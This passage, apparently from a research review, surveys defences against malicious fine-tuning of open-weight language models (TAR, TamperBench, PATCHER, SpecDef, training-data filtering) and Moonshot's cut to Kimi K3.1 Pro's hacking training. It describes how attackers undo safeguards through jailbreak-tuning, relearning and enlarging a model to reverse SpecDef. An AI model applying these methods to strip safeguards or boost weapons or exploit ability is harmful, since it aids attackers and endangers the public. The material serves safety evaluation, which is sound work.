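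The average of 35.2% also obscures the attacks that worked, and an attacker needs only one. If 20 of the 26 attacks had left the score at 28%, for example, the other six would have raised it to about 59% on average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that protection varied when the attacker used unfamiliar learning rates or trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power. They expected that further training could easily fix these gaps.

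### The 2024 re-examination

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this kind of defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that its protection depended on the details of the attack. One of them, Peter Henderson, had himself proposed an early version of the defence for a smaller kind of language model.

Qi and colleagues' main warning was that even an honest evaluation can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. In the relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, for example, TAR held at a low learning rate but failed at higher ones.

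They advised researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attacks. Others can check a claim such as "resists 500 steps of fine-tuning at these learning rates", but it is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because people who download the weights can use any settings.

### TamperBench

Researchers had also been testing their defences with different attacks and measures of harm, so nobody could tell which defence was best. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests, *TamperBench*, first released in February. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added, including TAR. For each attack on each model, a program tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result.

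An automatic grader scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To measure damage to useful skills, the researchers gave the model 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU and has up to ten answer choices per question. They counted an attack only if it lowered the exam score by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the settings that maximised harm reduced one defended model's exam score from 40% to zero. A model that damaged may comply with every request but is unlikely to give useful instructions for anything.

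Every model had at least one serious weakness. The most effective attacks were usually variants of jailbreak-tuning, in which only 2% of the training examples are harmful, or 100 in a set of 5,000.

The February version named a defence called Triplet as probably the best. It trains a model to keep its internal activity for harmful requests well apart from that for harmless ones. Triplet lowered the average harm score across malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52 and left the exam score at 44%. But under the worst attack, the harm score was 0.87 with Triplet and 0.88 without it. Triplet would therefore not stop someone who works through the list of attacks, though it might stop someone who gives up after trying one.

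Triplet loses most of its lead in a revised version of the benchmark. Its worst score, 0.85, is the same as the undefended model's, and its average from a second automatic grader is 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR does better, with an average of 0.41 from the same grader and a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's, though that difference was 0.21 in the February version. The same research team got these different results for the same defences, which supports Qi and colleagues' concern about how people test them.

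TAR's resistance comes with a large loss of ability. The TAR model scored only 18% on the exam, while Triplet and the undefended model scored at least 40%. The questions asked for the letter of an answer, but 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't give one. When Hossain and colleagues used a grader that also accepted answers in words, the score rose to 24%. TAR may therefore seem safer partly because the model has become less capable.

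These comparisons are approximate because a score of 44% on 140 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. This makes it hard to say exactly which attacks stayed within the 10% limit. The defences in the benchmark also protect refusals, and Hossain and colleagues did not test methods that try to remove knowledge.

### Longer rehearsals

One possible reason for TAR's failures is that its rehearsed attacks are too short. TAR needs new attacks for every adjustment to the model, so long rehearsals take a great deal of computing power. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a June paper mainly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes PATCHER, a way to rehearse that takes less computing power.

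In PATCHER, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how much each weight changes. This list of changes is the attack vector. The developer then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to answer safely both with and without the attack vector added to its weights. This cycle repeats, each time with a new attack on the updated model. Fifteen cycles take 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack before each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. PATCHER took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, slightly less than TAR.

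In the main tests, the researchers attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps with a mixture of harmful examples and school maths problems. They repeated this with harmful examples from three collections. The rehearsals had used other examples from the first of them, BeaverTails. The share of harmful requests from a standard list, AdvBench, that the model then answered was:

| Attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
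|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56% | 91% | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 92% | 37% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% | 97% | 71% |

The first row is impressive, especially since the attack was nearly seven times as long as the rehearsals. PATCHER also made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts alone. But when the attacker used examples from Toxic-DPO, PATCHER was barely better than ordinary safety training. The defence also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and rehearsals longer than 300 steps added little.

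TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every row of the table. The researchers had to train their own version of TAR for this model, so their settings may not have suited it.

PATCHER makes rehearsal more efficient and effective, but it doesn't solve the problem Qi and colleagues identified. The attacker chooses the training examples after the developer publishes the weights, and the developer can't rehearse with every example an attacker might choose. The PATCHER experiments also included no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

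### Curvature and the size of a training step

Rosati and colleagues introduced SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, in the February 2026 paper that also contains their relearning tests. The method exploits the fact that training becomes unstable if the steps are too big, and it needs no rehearsals or harmful examples.

In each training step, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises or falls as a weight changes. It then changes the weight by the learning rate times the slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. The largest safe step depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes.

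Suppose the loss depends on one weight, w, and equals ½ × L × w², where L is the curvature. The lowest point is at w = 0, and the slope is L × w. If L is 1, w is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step takes w to 0.9, and each later step brings it another 10% closer to zero. If L is 100, the same learning rate takes w from 1 to −9 and then to 81, and w keeps getting further from zero with each step. The learning rate has to be below 0.02 to prevent this.

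In this simple case, a lower learning rate would solve the attacker's problem, because the steep slope offsets the lower rate. But a real model has billions of weights. If the loss is very steep in a few directions and gentle in the rest, a learning rate low enough for the steep directions makes progress in the gentle ones extremely slow.

Rosati and colleagues use a standard bound for accelerated training, the fastest kind possible for methods that rely only on the slope:

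number of steps ≥ √(2 × L × d² ÷ ε) − 1

Here d is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and ε is how close to the lowest possible loss the attacker wants to get. If d is 1 and ε is 0.01, a curvature of 2 gives √400 − 1, or 19 steps. Multiplying the curvature by 100, to 200, gives √40,000 − 1, or 199 steps, about ten times as many.

A tenfold slowdown would hardly hinder an attacker who needs 30 steps. A millionfold increase in curvature would multiply the number of steps by about 1,000, to 30,000. The bound assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which real models don't have, so it describes the general pattern but doesn't predict how long a particular attack will take.

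### How SpecDef raises the curvature

Each layer of a model multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, which stretches it more in some directions than in others. To apply SpecDef, the developer:

1. Chooses a few layers. Rosati and colleagues usually picked five at random.
2. Finds the directions in which each layer stretches the hidden state most, 25 per layer in their tests.
3. Multiplies the stretch in those directions by a large number, such as 10,000.
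4. Adds an extra layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

Suppose a layer that multiplies a number by 3 is replaced by one that multiplies it by 30,000, followed by one that multiplies it by 0.0001. The result is still three times the original number, so the model gives the same answers as before. But if a training step adds 0.0001 to the second layer's weight, the output doubles. Adding 0.0001 to the original weight of 3 would have changed the output by only about 0.003%.

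The procedure takes seconds. When Rosati and colleagues increased the stretch by a factor of up to a billion, scores on MMLU and several other tests changed by at most about one percentage point.

The researchers then applied SpecDef, with a multiplier of 10,000, to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology, and fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio questions. They tried five learning rates three times each, and every run broke down after about ten steps, with an average score below 20% at each rate. Without SpecDef, the same model took between 20 and 120 steps to pass 60%. Three training methods that take curvature into account also failed once the multiplier was 100,000, although such methods easily defeated earlier defences.

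If the multiplier is too small, SpecDef can help the attacker, because the steeper slope speeds up learning as long as training stays stable. At one learning rate, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI took 580 steps to reach the target score. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs took an average of 16 steps to reach the target or break down, and some reached it. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run broke down.

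### The limit theorem

The same paper proves that methods of this kind cannot guarantee security. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with only a linear increase in the model's size.

Rosati and colleagues measured this burden on the attacker using a model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker had to make the model about four times as large before it would learn quickly again, and with a multiplier of ten million, about ten times as large. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold therefore increased the required model size only about two and a half times. The attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming graphics cards have, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

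A tenfold increase would make the attack too expensive for nearly everyone on a model the size of Kimi K3, but a company or a well-funded group could still afford it on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The theorem applies to defences that slow training by raising the curvature of the loss. Under common assumptions about how neural networks behave, Rosati and colleagues show that a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight tables, and that an attacker can reverse any such change. The theorem doesn't cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge, because their protection doesn't depend on the speed of training. It also doesn't rule out approaches based on encryption or special hardware, which they recommend for future research.

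The need for expertise is not much of a barrier either, because one expert can alter the model and share it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that a capable AI model could do much of the engineering for an attacker, who would then mainly need money for computing.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, which means preventing unintended harm, from security against people who try to cause harm. They recommend SpecDef only for safety. They expect it to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

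Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning made most models more willing to answer harmful requests. Versions of Llama-3-8B had average harm scores of 0.41 to 0.62 afterwards, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3-8B.

SpecDef prevents harmful fine-tuning by preventing all fine-tuning, so the model can no longer learn anything new. It also adds layers that make the model bigger. The 360-million-parameter model grew to 876 million parameters when Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef throughout. The model became unstable when they tried storing its weights with fewer bits, which many people do to run a model on a home computer.

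These drawbacks remove much of the reason for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could block training only on chosen subjects. A hospital could then fine-tune the model on its own records, but the model would break down if someone tried to train it on dangerous viruses.

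## Leaving hazardous material out of training: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The theorem that limits SpecDef doesn't apply to a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, because an attacker would have to teach it the subject from the beginning. Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering its training data. In Deep Ignorance, the best test so far, small models trained without hazardous biology resisted far more retraining than models that had unlearned it, although the attack took little compute. The results are less encouraging for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model from October 2026. Moonshot left security material out of the later stages of its training, but the model can still write working exploits for most of the flaws in the company's own test.

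### A word list and a classifier

The training data for a language model can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two stages. In the first, a program counts how many blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", appear in each document. A language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a classifier evaluates the remaining documents and estimates whether each one deals with hazardous biology. For example, it might keep a news report about food poisoning that contains two of the terms.

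The classifier used only 0.83% as much computing as training the language model, because the word search left it only a minority of the documents to check. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, because they preferred losing some harmless biology to letting hazardous biology through. This filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in a final, more specialised phase. They repeated a few of the remaining documents to bring the filtered models' training data up to 550 billion tokens, so differences between the models should come from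 the content of the data rather than the amount.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. On the harder 868-question subset of WMDP-Bio, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, much like RMU, scrambles a finished model's hidden states for hazardous text. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models scored lower than the circuit-broken ones and did no better than guessing. That format leaves less room for test-taking tricks, so it is probably the better measure of what the models know.

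These models are weak by current standards. The researchers trained them only long enough for a model trained on unfiltered data to score above 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and never taught them to hold a conversation. By 2025 several leading developers had also mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

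### Seventeen hours on two chips

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the documents that had supplied the word list, which were the kind of text the filter had kept out. The attack lasted 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens in two passes through the documents. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted the attack throughout.

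Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering also doesn't restrict training on other subjects, whereas SpecDef does.

The attack was small in absolute terms. It used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' training data, and each run took about 17 hours on two chips. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, a run costs $136. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker with that budget and that text would fail, but it doesn't show what an attacker with $10,000 could do.

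O'Brien and colleagues accept this, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect a shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP documents and questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for text about real weapons, cost over $200,000 to produce, and the real text would take more expertise to assemble.

The cost of the data is a weaker barrier than it looks, because the $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for material on hacking and chemistry, and because a collection of documents is as easy to copy as a model. Somebody could also run a filter over public web pages and keep what it flags.

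A more demanding test would train the filtered model on everything the filter removed. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 8.4% of the 500 billion tokens in the main training data, or 42 billion, which is 138 times as many as the attack used. At the same speed, the training would take about 4,700 chip-hours and cost nearly $19,000. Few people would spend that on a private project, but a small company could.

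### Retraining on quiz questions

Rosati and colleagues got a very different result when they included the strictly filtered model in their relearning tests. At the highest learning rate they used, 0.00003, it passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps, or roughly 750 questions:

| Version of the model | Score before | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama | 48% | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
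| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 41% | 126 |

The results probably disagree mainly because the training material differed. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text and tested on questions whose answers are hard to guess. Rosati and colleagues trained on some of the test's own questions and tested on others, without removing those that are easy to guess. In the full set, the longest answer is often correct, so a model could score above 60% by learning a few such patterns from the training questions, along with a little biology. The filtered model scored 41% before any retraining, which suggests it was already using some of these patterns.

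The learning rate may also have mattered. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002, which lies between the two rates that Rosati and colleagues tried on this model. At the lower rate, 0.00001, the model reached only 48% after 510 steps. The best control would be the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained alongside the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered model only with Llama, a stronger model with different training data, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the model's general weakness.

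Even so, the filtered model resisted for almost twice as many steps as TAR, the best of the other models in that comparison apart from SpecDef. Both teams therefore found filtering more durable than unlearning, but their figures for how many steps it can withstand differ by a factor of about 80. A developer who quotes the 10,000 steps should add that the training was on scientific papers.

### Supplying the missing text

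A model can still use a fact that was left out of its training if the user pastes in a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a Claude model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstracts.

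Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts. It scrambles the processing of hazardous text, so it can work even when the answer is in the prompt. The researchers therefore combined it with filtering, and the combination also made the models harder to attack with prompts that contained worked examples. But when they fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination.

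How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model. This is a good answer for a trained biologist, but less convincing for a novice who needs the paper explained or for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers by itself. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test either of the latter cases.

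The same weakness can be useful to a developer that keeps the weights private. The developer could offer everyone the filtered model and give vetted virologists access to a database of the missing papers, without training a second model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology made them better at spotting likely answers.

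### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss short hazardous passages. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Its developers would have had to delete a lot of useful English text to prevent that.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. A classifier first marks each token as medical or not. The developer then has two options:

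- With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them.
- With removal, a blank marker also replaces these tokens, so the model never sees them.

Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. When asked open-ended questions about health, the models often produced nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

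Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens from the training data helped a model learn which questions to refuse, although some researchers had worried that an ignorant model wouldn't recognise them. After they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model did worse because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

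Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model to the same level. Matching the 1.8-billion-parameter model with tokens removed would take about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train it, which is the 7,000-fold slowdown the paper reports. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

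The estimate for token removal must also be extrapolated from a trend, since the largest unfiltered model used much less than 7,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The slowdown grew steadily with model size, which is promising for larger models, but nobody has tested token filtering at the size of Kimi K3.

A 7,000-fold slowdown in training doesn't make an attack 7,000 times as expensive. An attacker who downloads a filtered model doesn't have to repeat its training. The model already knows English, biology and a good deal else, and needs only the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. Compared with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the attacker needed the following amounts of text:

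| Safeguard | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 times |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 times |

Removing tokens is clearly the best of these methods, but a factor of 13 is modest. If an attacker could undo RMU with $100 of computing, undoing token removal would cost about $1,300. The ratio also changes with model size. As the models grew, the text needed to undo each method fell as a share of the original training, and it fell fastest for RMU.

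The 1.5 for document filtering is hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering was more than ten times as durable as methods applied after training. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine, which is much broader than the weapons-related biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, so more of it may remain in documents about other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered more aggressively, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced missed medical text against wrongly deleted text. Finally, Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve a lot through vocabulary and style before the model can answer a medical question.

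Errors in marking the tokens quickly weakened the filter, and the best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but this somewhat reduces the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that a very large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

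### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end, covering hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot built on a finished model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on filtered data. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and Moonshot could limit only what the new training added.

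*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a post in a daily AI newsletter, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the additional training went on. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data, used between general training and the final stages, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at exercises. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages for the public release but kept the general coding tasks.

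It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing while the usual protections are on. It has three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the scores for K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek:

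| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

The additional training raised the score by almost 48 points without the security data and would have raised it by 57 with it. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the gain. The released model still scores well over twice as high on this test as K3, whose hacking skills had already worried the British and American governments in July.

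The last column of the table is an inference. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks, although 42 or another multiple would also fit. If there were 21, the security data made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The comparison is still valuable because developers rarely publish scores for the same model with and without a safeguard. But it is stronger evidence that the released model is good at hacking than that the filter reduced that ability.

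### From three attempts to six

An attacker who runs the model at home doesn't have to stop after three attempts. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that each attempt is independent of the others. The released model fails 19% of the time in a round of three attempts, so it fails in two rounds 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, of the time:

share solved within six attempts = 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

Under the same assumptions, the model would solve 89% of the tasks within four attempts and 94% within five, so one or two extra attempts per task would make up for the missing security data.

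Because real tasks differ in difficulty, 96% is an upper bound for six independent attempts. Suppose the model fails all three attempts in a round 5% of the time on four-fifths of the tasks and 75% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is still 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 19%. After six attempts, it falls to 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.75², or about 11%, so the model solves about 89% of the tasks. In the extreme case, the model always solves 81% of the tasks and never solves the others, so extra attempts don't help. Six independent attempts therefore solve between 81% and 96% of the tasks. An attacker who gives the model notes on what went wrong could do better than that attacker would with independent attempts.

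### Moonshot's reasons

According to Maier, Moonshot doesn't want open weights to push the limits of AI hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that dangerous abilities should spread gradually, and that defenders need open models too, such as for checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

Bengio and colleagues identified a weakness in marginal-risk arguments like this one, which is that small added risks accumulate. If each open release only has to be worse at hacking than the closed models, the permitted level of hacking ability rises with every closed release. The closed models also have classifiers, whereas K3.1 Pro's users can run it without any. Open-weight models do help defenders too. Hugging Face, for example, used one to investigate a break-in.

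K3.1 Pro scores slightly below DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test, but would have scored above it if Moonshot had not cut the security data.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026), an outside evaluation, gives a better idea of what the released model can do. It reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a level no open-weight model had reached before, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but five months after its release in June, anyone could download a model with similar results on these networks, even though K3.1 Pro's developer had deliberately held back its hacking skills.

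### No published relearning test

Nobody appears to have published a relearning test on K3.1 Pro since its weights became available. In November, one uploader was already advertising an unrestricted version, but removing refusals doesn't teach the model the security material that Moonshot left out.

Such a test would be expensive for most researchers, because K3.1 Pro is as big as K3 and fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it. An attacker would face the same expense but could look for a hosting company that offers fine-tuning, or train only a small set of added weights. The training material is easier to get than material on hazardous biology, because security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of flaws and how to exploit them.

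The result would also matter less than it would for *Deep Ignorance*, because tamper resistance can only preserve the reduction in ability that filtering achieved, here about 9.5 points on an in-house test. Retraining with Moonshot's own security data would presumably bring the score back to about 90%. Even if the missing ability could not be recovered, the model would still solve 81% of the tasks.

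### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge because each fact appears in only a few documents. A model trained without any description of a particular virus experiment can't easily work out the result from general biology. They contrast such facts with general tendencies, such as producing abusive language. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it, perhaps because the training data contained too little abuse for the models to learn to recognise it.

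A model can learn much of the skill of writing exploits from harmless work. To repair a program that crashes, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, follow what happens in memory, guess the cause and test that guess. Someone who wants to take over the program does much the same. Moonshot could have removed more hacking ability by also cutting the general coding tasks, but coding is one of the main uses it sells the model for.

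Filters also select text by subject, so they can miss text that improves a skill but is about something else. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which looks for medical knowledge, could miss a passage that makes a model better at medicine without mentioning it. A filter for hacking could miss almost any good explanation of how computers manage memory.

Moonshot's test also gives the model the source code and a hint, which supply many of the facts it might lack. The test resembles the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, in which the filtered models also did well. Removing the security data might have a bigger effect on a test in which a model had to find an unknown flaw in a large program without a hint.

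The two cases don't prove that facts are easier to withhold than skills, because they differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, while Moonshot filtered only the last stages, after the model had already learned about security. K3.1 Pro is also about 400 times as big as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and may have needed fewer examples to learn. Late filtering or size could explain part of Moonshot's disappointing result.

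Making a biological weapon also takes more than facts, because it requires planning experiments and working out why they failed. A model might learn to help with that from ordinary laboratory science. WMDP-Bio mostly tests factual knowledge, so it would not show whether a filtered model could still give that help.

A fairer comparison would train two coding models from scratch, leaving security text out of one model's training data, and measure how well each writes exploits before and after retraining. A small pair would be affordable but might be too weak to write exploits at all, while a pair as capable as K3.1 Pro would mean paying to train a leading model twice.
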